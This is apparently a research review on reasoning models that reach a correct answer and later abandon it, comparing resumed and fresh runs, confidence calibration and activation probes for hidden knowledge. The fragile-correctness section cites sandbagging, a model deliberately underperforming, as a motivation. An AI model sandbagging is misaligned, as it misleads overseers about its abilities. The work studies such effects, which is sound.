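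The effect does not rule out real damage in very long traces. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, changed answers improved accuracy by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 21.8. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* found that, across six models, later steps mostly leave accuracy unchanged, though losses become more common relative to gains. *When More Thinking Hurts*, by a different team, found more losses than gains beyond 10,000 tokens. It counted changes within individual traces, so survivorship alone cannot explain that result.

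### Comparing resumed accuracy with fresh accuracy

The 47.9% success rate from the affected points shows whether reaching the right answer helped the model only when compared with fresh accuracy, which is how often the model solves the same problems starting from the question. If fresh accuracy is also 48%, reaching the answer made no difference. If it is 20%, the trace carried information about the answer, even though the model often went on to lose the answer. If it is 70%, the trace had already left the model worse off than at the start.

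Zhou and colleagues do not report, even in their appendices, how often new runs solve the 12 affected problems. Their eight-run study covered ten of the 12 with the same token limit, so they could calculate this for those ten from existing data. The published results give only a loose upper limit. On problems where one trace lost a right answer, 23.8% of the other traces did too, so at most 76.2% of those other traces can have ended with the right answer.

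An average over all the affected problems could also mislead. In the experiment with eight resumed runs, the success rate was 12.5% at the six points where the right answer seldom survived and 87.5% at the other six. If fresh accuracy were 40% on every problem, the partial trace would have hurt the model in the first group and helped it in the second. The average would hide both effects, because 50% against 40% would look like a small benefit.

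Comparing resumed and fresh runs on a single problem takes many runs. With eight of each, the standard error of the difference between rates of 48% and 20% is about 23 points, nearly as large as the 28-point difference. With 50 of each, it falls to about 9 points.

Resumed and fresh runs must also have the same total length, as in Bulut's comparison. On a set of problems that Ministral-3 did not solve almost at once, the share it could solve from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. A run resumed at 2,048 tokens and given another 2,048 should therefore be compared with a fresh run of 4,096 tokens.

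When Bulut matched the totals exactly, resuming beat starting afresh in all nine cases, with a median advantage of 31 points, so the partial traces clearly contained useful work. But when fresh runs were given up to 8,192 tokens, they equalled the success rate of the resumed runs in nine of a wider set of 13 cases. The partial traces mostly saved the model work it could have done again. Bulut also selected traces with high resumed accuracy, which favours resuming, and did not cut them at the point where the model reached a right answer it later dropped.

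### Evidence from larger models

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace after 75% of its tokens, let the model finish it again, and recorded whether it gave the same final answer. They tested models with up to 120 billion parameters on mathematics and science problems. To compare right and wrong answers on the same problems, they included only those the model had answered both ways.

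Right answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, right answers returned 95.5% of the time and wrong ones 61.7%. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, the figures were 66.0% and 22.3%. The gap was smallest for a 9B Nemotron model on the same science problems, where right answers returned 45.0% of the time and wrong ones 37.5%.

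An answer that returns is therefore more likely to be right, but wrong answers return too often for recurrence alone to show that the model knows the answer. Part of the gap in return rates could also arise without any influence from the trace. A model that gives the right answer in 50% of its fresh attempts and each of five wrong answers in 10% would repeat a right answer 50% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, even if the first attempt had no influence on the second.

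The science results suggest that the trace does add something. GPT-OSS-120B solved about 34% of those problems in a single attempt, but it returned to its right answers 66.0% of the time after resumption. The comparison is rough, because the second figure leaves out problems that the model always or never solved. Iwase and colleagues also study final answers, so their results do not show how often the model would return to a right answer it had dropped.

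### Whether the text supplies the answer

Even when resumed accuracy is well above fresh accuracy, the advantage may come from the text rather than from anything the model knew independently of it. When Bachmann and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B the opening parts of traces by two stronger models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose quickly as it received more of the trace. Across their experiments, as little as 20% of a stronger model's reasoning let a weaker model solve problems it had previously failed, using steps it had not worked out itself.

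A model that resumes its own trace is continuing text it wrote, but it can also return to a number it wrote by luck, such as the "maybe 18?" in the bare version of the divisor trace.

Researchers could check for this by deleting the right answer from the trace before resuming it. In the worked version, the model could still use the corrected factorisation to calculate 18 again. In the bare version, nothing supporting 18 would be left, so resumed accuracy should fall back towards fresh accuracy.

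## How confident was the model in the answer it dropped?

A model may reach the right answer on many reruns but have little confidence in it each time. If it gave the right answer a probability of 95% before dropping it, that is better evidence of latent knowledge than a probability of 35%. But this depends on whether the 95% is reliable, and on whether the model was less confident in the wrong answers it dropped.

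### Three measures of confidence

The measure that takes the least compute is the probability of the forced answer. Ballon and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, so they can read this probability from a single token, the letter of the chosen option. Answers to mathematics problems often take several tokens, so *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long.

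The geometric mean is not the probability that the model gives the answer. If a model writes "1" with a probability of 0.9 and then "8" with a probability of 0.4, it will answer 18 in 36% of attempts, but the geometric mean is 0.6. If the probability of "5" after the "1" is 0.5, the geometric mean for 15 is 0.67, so the values for these two competing answers add up to more than 1.

Agreement among samples is the share of runs from one point that give the same answer, and it takes more computation to measure. As with stop-now and continue-on accuracy, immediate answers show how strongly the model favours its current answer, and full continuations show which answer it is likely to finish with.

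Some researchers summarize the sampled answers by their entropy, which is low when one answer dominates and high when the answers are evenly spread. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that entropy does not identify the leading answer. For example, the entropy is the same whether a model gives the answer 12 a probability of 70% and the answer 18 a probability of 30%, or the reverse. A study of dropped answers therefore needs the probability of each candidate.

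Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, usually as a percentage. *CALIBER* (2026) does this before and after the reasoning, treating the first figure as the model's estimate of whether it can solve the question and the second as its estimate of whether its answer is right. The two are easy to confuse partway through a trace. A model that has just proposed 18 might state 80% because it expects to solve the problem eventually, so researchers should ask specifically how likely 18 is to be correct.

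### How well confidence matches accuracy

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) defines perfect calibration for an answer together with the reasoning that led to it. Calibration is perfect when an answer with confidence q also has probability q of being right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. If half the answers have 90% confidence but are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence but are right 50% of the time, the error is 0.15.

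Hosseini and colleagues took 480 traces by an 8B Nemotron model on AIME 2024 and forced an answer before every "Wait". Answers the model gave a higher probability were more likely to be correct, and the link was even clearer for matching the model's final answer. After the probability first reached 0.95, the model still wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens. This extra reasoning barely changed accuracy on average, though gains in some traces may have cancelled out losses in others.

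Hosseini and colleagues warn that a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is right 80% of the time. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose through the trace for right and wrong answers alike. Early in the trace, models were 5 to 15 percentage points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on GPQA-Diamond, and 10 to 30 points more confident on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. By the end, the gap had nearly vanished for most models. High confidence in a dropped answer is therefore weaker evidence if the model dropped it late.

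Training may be part of the reason. A model rewarded only for right answers does best by always giving the answer most likely to be right. If it estimates a 45% chance that 15 is right and a 35% chance that 18 is, it should answer 15 every time. The forced answer could then have a probability near 100%, and the samples could agree almost perfectly, even though the answer is right only 45% of the time.

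The text of the trace can also raise the score. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence breaks down once the reasoning includes an answer, because that answer strongly biases the probabilities that follow.

A given score also doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Lee, Han and Kim (2026) report in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* that confidence thresholds rarely transfer between models and datasets, and that token-based scores tend to level off near their maximum once the reasoning is on track. A score above 0.9 may therefore be routine in one model and unusual in another.

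Agreement among samples seems to be better calibrated when models reason. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Reasoning worsened the calibration of their token probabilities in most settings. For InternVL3-9B on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, the calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and test that allowed a comparison, and with reasoning, agreement was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of 16 settings.

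Even the best measure, agreement between samples, can be far off. For Gemma3-4B on MathVista, reasoning cut the error in this measure from 0.521 to 0.268, which is still an average gap of 27 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The samples in such a test are also separate attempts, whereas continuations of one trace share all the text before the cut, including any mistakes, and so may agree too often.

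There is least evidence about the confidence a model states partway through a trace. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), a study of calibration in reasoning models, calls for new benchmarks to test calibration at intermediate steps. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that more reasoning can make small models more confident without making them proportionally more correct. It tested them on problems designed to trap the model, and it does not present the effect as a general law.

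In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained four models to state a percentage that matched their forced-answer score at points within their own traces. Although the training never rewarded shorter reasoning, the models then wrote 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, with no significant change in accuracy. Training on randomly shuffled percentages had a weaker effect or none. These results suggest some link between a model's confidence and when it stops reasoning. But the models learned to predict their own token probabilities rather than how often they were right, so if the scores were overconfident, the stated percentages would be too.

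### The fragile correctness study

*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used both the model's confidence and reruns. It started from a finding in Anthropic's system card that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on a software engineering test at its highest thinking setting than at the next one down. The author proposed that models can enter a state of "fragile correctness", where they favour the right answer but further reasoning can move them away from it. The author hoped that such cases would help researchers understand sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

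The study tested Google's Gemma 4 12B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond. The author made the model answer at each tenth of the trace, following the method of Ballon and colleagues. An answer loss occurs when at least one of these forced answers is right but the final answer is wrong.

| Test | Questions | Answer losses | Normalised losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 122 (12.2%) | 37 (3.7%) |
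| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 57 (28.8%) | 15 (7.6%) |
| Both | 1,198 | 179 (14.9%) | 52 (4.3%) |

The post's text describes normalised losses only as a subset of answer losses and does not give the rule for selecting them, so the 52 cases can't be read as losses above a particular level of confidence.

Ballon and colleagues found lower rates in five other models, at 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro and 7% to 11% on GPQA-Diamond. They compared only the answer before any reasoning with the final answer, so they would have missed a right answer that the model reached and then dropped while reasoning.

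Guessing would also produce the higher rate on GPQA-Diamond. By the multiple-choice formula, a single dropped option would be right by chance 33% of the time with four options and 11% with ten. The author accepts that the overall loss rate is not direct evidence of fragile correctness, because the model could have guessed the right answer.

Reruns gave somewhat better evidence. When Gemma retried the affected questions from scratch, it lost a right answer in 46.8% of cases on both tests, far more often than on questions it had originally answered correctly or had got wrong throughout. More than half of these repeated losses came after it had given the right answer a probability above 0.9 (25.2% of all cases on one test and 24% on the other).

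These percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases if there were 250 runs per test. That matches another part of the study, which used 25 answer-loss questions from each test and ran each question ten times. If the percentages come from those same runs, they depend on only 25 questions per test, and the standard error of the 46.8% could be as large as 10 percentage points.

The author suggests that the high-confidence cases are less likely to be random guesses. They are evidence against Gemma spreading its probability evenly over the options. But forced-answer scores are often too high, and the post does not report how often Gemma scored a wrong option above 0.9 and then dropped it. The author also concedes that hard questions could explain the recurrence. A model that struggles with a question is more likely to guess, and so more likely to pick the right option and then drop it again.

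A commenter asked whether the reruns had started from the question or from the point where the model had the right answer, since a rerun from the question might mainly measure how hard the question is. The commenter proposed keeping the trace up to that point, removing the prompt that forces an answer, and sampling several continuations. If most of them ended wrong, that would mean the state was fragile.

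The author confirmed that the reruns had started from the question and agreed that such a result would add some evidence. But a model that had guessed the right option on a hard question would also usually fail to end on it, so the result would not distinguish fragile correctness from guessing. This is a fair objection to resumed runs alone, though comparing their accuracy with that of runs started from the question would show whether reaching the answer had helped. The proposed test could also have counted against fragility, since the original loss would look like a fluke if most continuations had ended on the right answer.

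The author then tried to prevent the losses by training probes on Gemma's internal activations and stopping the trace when a probe gave a warning. The most useful probe was trained to detect points where the current answer was right and the final one would be wrong. It raised accuracy by at most 5.2% on questions with an answer loss and 8.3% on those with a normalised loss. Since Gemma lost a right answer in nearly half of its reruns on the affected questions, stopping at the right point every time should have raised accuracy much more. The two figures are the best results from probes at 13 layers, so luck may have inflated them.

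A probe that predicted any future change of answer was the most accurate but the least useful for deciding when to stop the model's reasoning, probably because it also flagged moments when the model was about to correct a mistake. The author attributes the weak results partly to the training data. Only 1,085 of the 13,500 examples came before the model dropped a right answer, and in most of those it had given that answer with low confidence. This suggests that in many of these cases the model was guessing or had only partial knowledge.

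### A calibrated model also drops right answers

Even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence will abandon some right answers. Suppose it gives 18 a 30% chance of being right, 15 a 60% chance, and other numbers the remaining 10%. Its best choice is to reject 18 and answer 15.

In 100 cases like this, the dropped answer, 18, will be right in 30. The model will end wrong in 40, so 75% of its wrong traces will contain the right answer, even though it used its partial knowledge as well as possible.

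Dropping a correct answer needs special explanation only if the model was highly confident in it. A calibrated model that is 90% sure of an answer should seldom have reason to reject it later.

### How often high confidence should collapse

Calibration, by definition, limits how often this can happen. The limits below are calculated from that definition and are not published measurements. They rely on Ville's inequality, a theorem that Lee and colleagues use to design a rule for stopping traces early. The theorem applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and is never expected to rise. For example, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 7 is at most one in seven.

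A calibrated credence has no predictable drift, so neither does doubt, meaning 1 minus the credence. When credence in an answer reaches 90%, doubt is 10%, and its expected later value is also 10%. For credence to fall to 30%, doubt must rise to 70%, seven times its earlier level. The probability that this happens at any point in the rest of the trace is at most 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, however often the researcher checks.

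Suppose a calibrated model's credence in some answer reaches 90% in 1,000 traces. The answer is right in 900 of them. The model's credence can later fall to 30% in at most 143 traces, and the answer is right in 30% of those, or about 43. In this extreme case, its credence rises to 100% in the other 857 traces, and all of those answers are right, which brings the total back to 900. A calibrated model would therefore drop a right answer in this way in at most about 4% of the traces that reached 90%.

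The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The model's credence is calibrated at every point, given everything in the trace so far, and not just on average.
- The credence concerns the same answer throughout. Stop-now accuracy does not qualify, because the forced answer can change.
- The researcher includes every trace that reached 90%, whatever its final answer.
- The model drops an answer only when its credence has fallen to 30% or lower.

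The last assumption affects the result most. If the model dropped an answer when its confidence in it fell to 50%, this could happen in up to 20% of the traces. Half of the dropped answers would be right, so the limit would rise from 4% to 10%. That is the highest possible rate for a model that always gives its most probable answer, because such a model would never drop an answer to which it assigned a probability above 50%.

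A higher rate would mean that the model was miscalibrated at 90%, or that its credence was unstable and moved without good reason. Researchers can also measure instability without an answer key. If credence in an answer starts at p and stays calibrated, the squares of its later changes add up to at most p(1 − p) on average. For a starting credence of 50%, the limit is 0.25. A single fall from 90% to 30% contributes 0.36, so a calibrated model can't make swings of that size in most of its traces.

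Gemma's results allow a rough comparison with these limits. About 12% of the MMLU-Pro questions had an answer loss, and in about a quarter of the reruns on those questions, Gemma lost the right answer after a score above 0.9. Those reruns would make up about 3% of reruns on the whole test. The same calculation gives about 7% for GPQA-Diamond. Both figures would be higher if they included losses on the other questions or left out traces that never reached 0.9.

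So the GPQA-Diamond rate is probably above the 4% limit and may be above 10%. The comparison is less clear for MMLU-Pro. An excess would not show that Gemma knew the answers it dropped, because overconfident scores could explain it. Ballon and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in other models measured in the same way.

### Picking the peak afterwards

Reporting the highest confidence a model reached in a dropped answer can easily make that answer look more firmly held than it was. In the extreme example of 1,000 traces, credence rose to 100% in 857 traces, while in the other 143 it peaked at 90% and then fell. Only 30% of the answers in those 143 traces were right. Credence was perfectly calibrated at every moment, but the 90% peak overstated how often these answers were right, because a researcher can identify a peak only after seeing that confidence went no higher.

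Noise makes the problem worse because more checkpoints mean more chances of a misleadingly high score. The same problem affects the search for the best stopping point in a wrong trace. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) found that confidence reached a high, stable level early in correct traces but kept fluctuating for longer in incorrect ones. Incorrect traces, which are the ones that could contain an abandoned right answer, are therefore the most likely to produce a high peak by chance.

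Lee and colleagues account for repeated checks by accumulating evidence over the trace. Their rule starts with a score of 1, raises it when the model's confidence is above its recent trend, and lowers it when confidence is below. At a 5% significance level, the rule accepts the current answer once the score reaches 20. If confidence has no tendency to rise above its trend, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the trace is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. This guarantee covers only how confidence moves, so a model that grew steadily more confident in a wrong answer could still trigger the rule.

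A simpler option for a study of dropped answers is to fix the moment of measurement in advance, for example by always using the first checkpoint after a candidate answer appears, whether it is right or wrong.

### Comparing dropped answers on the same problem

Looking only at dropped answers that proved correct is just as misleading. In the example of 1,000 traces, the model rejected 43 correct answers and 100 wrong ones after giving each 90% confidence, so most of these rejections were right. To a researcher who saw only the 43 correct answers, they would look like strong evidence that the model knew the answer it dropped was right.

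The remedy is to compare the model's confidence in the right answers it dropped with its confidence in the wrong ones. The AUROC summarizes this comparison. It is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose that over several runs of the divisor problem, the model drops 18 twice, with confidence of 0.9 and 0.7, and drops wrong answers with confidence of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Five answers are far too few for a firm conclusion, but a similar result over many problems would show that the model tended to be more confident in the right answers it dropped than in the wrong ones.

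Right and wrong dropped answers must be compared within the same problem, because the model's confidence might reflect only how difficult the problem is. Suppose a model drops ten answers on an easy problem, eight of them right, and is 0.9 confident in each. On a hard problem, it drops ten answers, two of them right, and is 0.4 confident in each. If ties count as half, the AUROC for all 20 answers together is a seemingly impressive 0.80, even though the model was exactly as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones within each problem.

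Hosseini and colleagues pooled traces from all 30 AIME problems, so the rising curve they found could be due to easy problems supplying most of the high scores and most of the right answers. In their study of resumed traces, Iwase and colleagues avoided this issue by using only problems that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly.

The comparison should also match answers by their position in the trace, because confidence tends to rise as the model reasons. If a model usually drops wrong answers early and right answers late, the right ones will have higher scores even if the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. Both kinds of answer should have similar support in the preceding text, since a forced answer will probably score higher after "so the answer is 18" than after "maybe 18?".

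Repeated runs with forced answers, like those in *Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, could supply the necessary data, because at every checkpoint the model gives a probability to each option, including the wrong ones it later drops. If Gemma dropped wrong options after scores above 0.9 as readily as right ones, the 25% recurrence would show only that it becomes overconfident on hard questions and then switches answers. If its high scores before a switch fell mostly on the right option, guessing would be a much less plausible explanation.

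## Do the model's internal states mark the dropped answer as correct?

A model's output can overstate its confidence in a dropped answer or leave out information the model holds, so some researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. If a probe trained on these numbers scored a dropped right answer above the wrong one that replaced it, that would be evidence that the activations contained information the final answer did not reflect.

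### Building a correctness probe

Zhang and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight reasoning models: QwQ-32B and five models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH, AIME and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic questions), with at most 1,000 training problems from each.

To prepare the data, Zhang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and started a new section wherever a paragraph contained an expression such as "wait" or "another way". The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any candidate answer from each section and compared it with the answer key. The researchers merged each section without an answer into the nearest section that had one.

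They then recorded the last layer's activations at the last token of each section. The probe converts these activations into a probability that the section's answer is right. They searched over probe designs, including ones with a small hidden layer, but the best design was often a simple weighted sum. For the divisor trace, the probe would score 12, 18 and 15 separately, and the training data would label only 18 as right, even though the trace ends with a wrong answer.

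The table shows the AUROC for one of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, when the training and test problems came from the same set or from different ones.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 | – |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but the GSM8K probe was close to chance on logic questions. The logic probe scored 0.74 on MATH, ten points below the probe trained on MATH. It ranked AIME answers well, but its calibration error was 0.31, so its scores were poor estimates of how likely an answer was to be right. When training and test problems came from the same dataset, calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across the six models.

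Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an answer would be right before the model wrote it. On MATH, the probe classified 79% of answers correctly at the end of a section, 69% halfway through and 65% after the first tenth. They conclude that the activations contain information about answers the model has not yet written.

Some of this has a simpler explanation. Kang and colleagues found that models usually repeat their previous candidate answer, so a probe that detected that this answer was correct could predict whether the next one would be, without any information about the future.

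### Whether models fail to use what they encode

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B early on MATH, ending each trace at the first candidate that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and accuracy did not change. Stopping after a fixed number of candidates gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

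They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. In the experiment, the model did keep working after the probe could have accepted its answer. But it had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, which contain a lot of checking, so it may have been copying that pattern rather than failing to use information it had encoded.

The savings are also weak evidence about abandoned answers. Most of the saved tokens probably came from traces in which the model would have kept its right answer. If the probe had often stopped the model just before it dropped a right answer, accuracy should have risen, unless early stops on wrong answers cancelled the gain. The stopping probes on Gemma described earlier were aimed directly at dropped right answers and recovered only a small share of them.

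### Common answers, easy problems and cues in the text

A probe can look accurate simply because most candidate answers are right. In the MATH training data for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 77% of the candidates were right, so a rule that accepted every answer would be about as accurate as the probe, whose accuracy was 79%. The probe for QwQ-32B on GSM8K accepted 99% of the right answers and nearly all of the wrong ones, yet its calibration error was only 0.03. A probe could have a calibration error of zero without separating right answers from wrong ones, if it gave every answer a score equal to the overall share of right answers.

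The AUROC does not have this weakness, but, as with confidence scores, a probe can get a high AUROC just by detecting easy problems. Bulut showed this by scoring each attempt by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, without using the trace. On 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, this score had an AUROC of 0.873, well within the range that studies of probes report, even though it used only one other attempt for most problems.

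Bulut shows that the usual, pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same problem. With hundreds of problems, λ is usually tiny. If λ is 1%, raising the AUROC within problems from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the pooled AUROC by only 0.004. A probe could therefore have a pooled AUROC of 0.84 and still do no better than chance at telling 18 from 15.

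Bulut also trained a probe on activations from the start of traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using data with 256 attempts per problem. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, the AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed close to chance up to 512 tokens. A version trained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of that small signal came from three problems, and in two of them the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones.

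Bulut predicts that Zhang and colleagues' figures would also shrink substantially if correct and incorrect answers were compared only within the same problem. But Zhang and colleagues' probes read the activations just after the model has proposed an answer, when there is more to judge than in the first few hundred tokens. Their data could settle whether the figures would shrink, because one trace can contain both right and wrong candidate answers.

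Cues in the text could also produce a high score. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for programs that judge a model's reasoning from its text. One test replaces the final answer with the correct one, and the other deletes the sentences that state the answer. Neither test changes the reasoning, so a program that judged the reasoning should perform about as well as before. Across five models and four sets of problems, the performance of many programs changed considerably.

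A probe could have the same weakness as those programs, even though it reads activations and they do not. Zhang and colleagues read the activations at the end of a section, which may come after the model has written that a check succeeded or that something looks wrong. The probe might then detect a statement such as "this confirms the answer" instead of a separate judgement that the answer is correct.

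### Comparing two answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested several of these explanations together. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The main experiments used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

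Kirin first read the activations just before the line with the final answer, but an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore ran a new test in which the probe had to predict whether the eventual answer would be right using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test excluded attempts that had already stated an answer in those tokens.

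Kirin compared the probe with the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, features of the question such as the required proof length, and two kinds of classifier given the same text as the probe. One used word frequencies and the other was DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model. A second question set contained only the harder questions and allowed comparisons between a right and a wrong attempt at the same question.

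| AUROC for predicting a right answer | All questions, first set | All questions, second set | Same question, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.530 | – |
| Token probabilities and question features | – | 0.681 | 0.52 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.641 | – | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa | 0.770 | – | 0.72 |
| Probe on activations | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.74 |

On the first set, the probe appeared to do much better than token probabilities. On the second set, the simple baseline with question features did as well as the probe. Combining the probe and the baseline gave 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the improvement could be zero.

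When Kirin compared two attempts at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Question difficulty cannot explain this, because it is the same for both attempts. The 74% figure comes from only 73 pairs, drawn from 43 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 83%. Over all 237 available pairs, the figure was 71%.

The probe may have been detecting how early an attempt stated its final answer, rather than whether that answer was correct. The wrong attempt stated its final answer earlier than the right one in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. The text classifiers did about as well as the probe at the same task, so the activations did not clearly reveal anything that was missing from the text.

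The result also did not hold in other conditions. The probe identified the correct attempt in 53% of pairs within GSM8K problems, and in 57% of pairs on the logic questions with another version of the model. Neither figure is clearly different from chance. After the controls, only a modest signal remains, on one type of logic question in one small model, and a reader of the text can detect it too. Kirin's pairs also consist of separate attempts rather than candidates within one trace.

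### A definition of hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge in a way that could be adapted to dropped answers. It measures a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score ranks the answers better, on average, than every external score does, by a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

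One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. The researchers compared each of two correct wordings with each of four incorrect ones, for eight pairs in total. The correct wording scored higher in three pairs when they used the output probabilities, in five when they asked the model whether each answer was true, and in all eight when they used a probe.

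Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with three models on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe scored on average 40% higher than the best external method, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Some of that gap may arise because the probe was trained on labelled answers to similar questions and the external scores were not. The researchers also tested only a few external methods, although the definition requires the probe to beat every external method. The questions were about isolated facts, such as a person's spouse or a book's author, so the figures do not apply to long reasoning.

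Ranking is still a better test than judging answers one at a time. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe that labels individual answers as right or wrong may only be detecting uncertainty. A model's internal states might indicate that 15 is doubtful without indicating that 18 is more likely to be correct.

The divisor trace has three candidates, so the right answer, 18, can be paired with each of the wrong ones, 12 and 15. Suppose a probe scores 12 at 0.2, 18 at 0.7 and 15 at 0.5. It ranks both pairs correctly. If the model's output probabilities at the end are 5% for 12, 30% for 18 and 60% for 15, they rank only the pair with 12 correctly. One trace proves nothing, but a similar gap over many traces would meet the definition if the probe also outperformed other external scores, such as the model's answers when prompted to judge each candidate.

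*Inside-Out* places each answer after the same question, but the candidates in a trace follow different text. A researcher could remove this difference by appending each candidate in turn to the same finished reasoning and reading the activations there. This would test whether the activations still contained information favouring 18 when the model answered 15. Reading the activations where each candidate first appeared would test only what information they contained at that point.

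### The dropped answer against the final one

The most direct test is to measure how often a probe scores an abandoned correct answer above the wrong final one. A probe with no relevant information would do so half the time.

No published study appears to report this figure. Zhang and colleagues label every candidate, so they could calculate it, but they report only results pooled over all candidates.

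A high AUROC on all traces does not predict the result of this test. Suppose each of 100 traces has one right and one wrong candidate, and the probe scores the right one higher in 80. If the model always ends on the higher-scoring candidate, it ends right in those 80 traces and wrong in the other 20, and the probe scores the dropped right answer lower in all 20. But if the model chooses between the candidates at random, about half of its traces end wrong, and the probe scores the dropped right answer higher in about 80% of those.

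The test would show whether the information the probe reads differs from whatever determined the model's choice. A figure well above 50% would support the view that the model had information it did not use, while one below 50% would suggest that the activations favoured the same wrong answer as the output.

The nearest evidence comes from *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), which studied wrong traces by two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. The researchers sampled continuations from points throughout each trace to test whether the model could still reach the right answer. Success remained possible throughout some traces, while in others it was possible at first but almost never happened after a certain step. A trace that drops a right answer could belong to either group.

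Their main probe predicted whether a trace would end in a correct answer. Over all traces, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, only slightly better than the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used features of the text. For the larger model, the probe rated the wrong final answer at least 50% likely to be right in 81% of the traces that one step had made unrecoverable, compared with 47% of the traces that had remained recoverable.

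This is weak evidence against hidden knowledge, because the activations often didn't clearly indicate that the final answer was wrong. But the probe could have scored a dropped right answer higher than the wrong final one. The probe was also trained on the outcome of the whole trace, so every step of the divisor trace would be labeled wrong in its training data, including the derivation of 18. A test of dropped answers needs a label for each candidate answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' data.

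The training method can reverse a probe's apparent result. The main probe usually scored unrecoverable traces above recoverable ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. Another probe used the same activations, but Subhnil and colleagues trained it largely on how often continuations succeeded, and its AUROC for the same comparison was 0.40. They also trained a probe to find the step at which a trace became unrecoverable, but in ten runs with the smaller model, it never did better than a rule that used only the trace's length.

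As with confidence, the study would need a comparison group of dropped wrong answers, taken from traces that ended on a different wrong answer. If the probe scores the dropped answer above the final one in 70% of traces where the dropped answer was right, and in 65% of traces where it was wrong, little of the apparent preference concerns correctness. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads the same text would show whether the activations add any information beyond the text.

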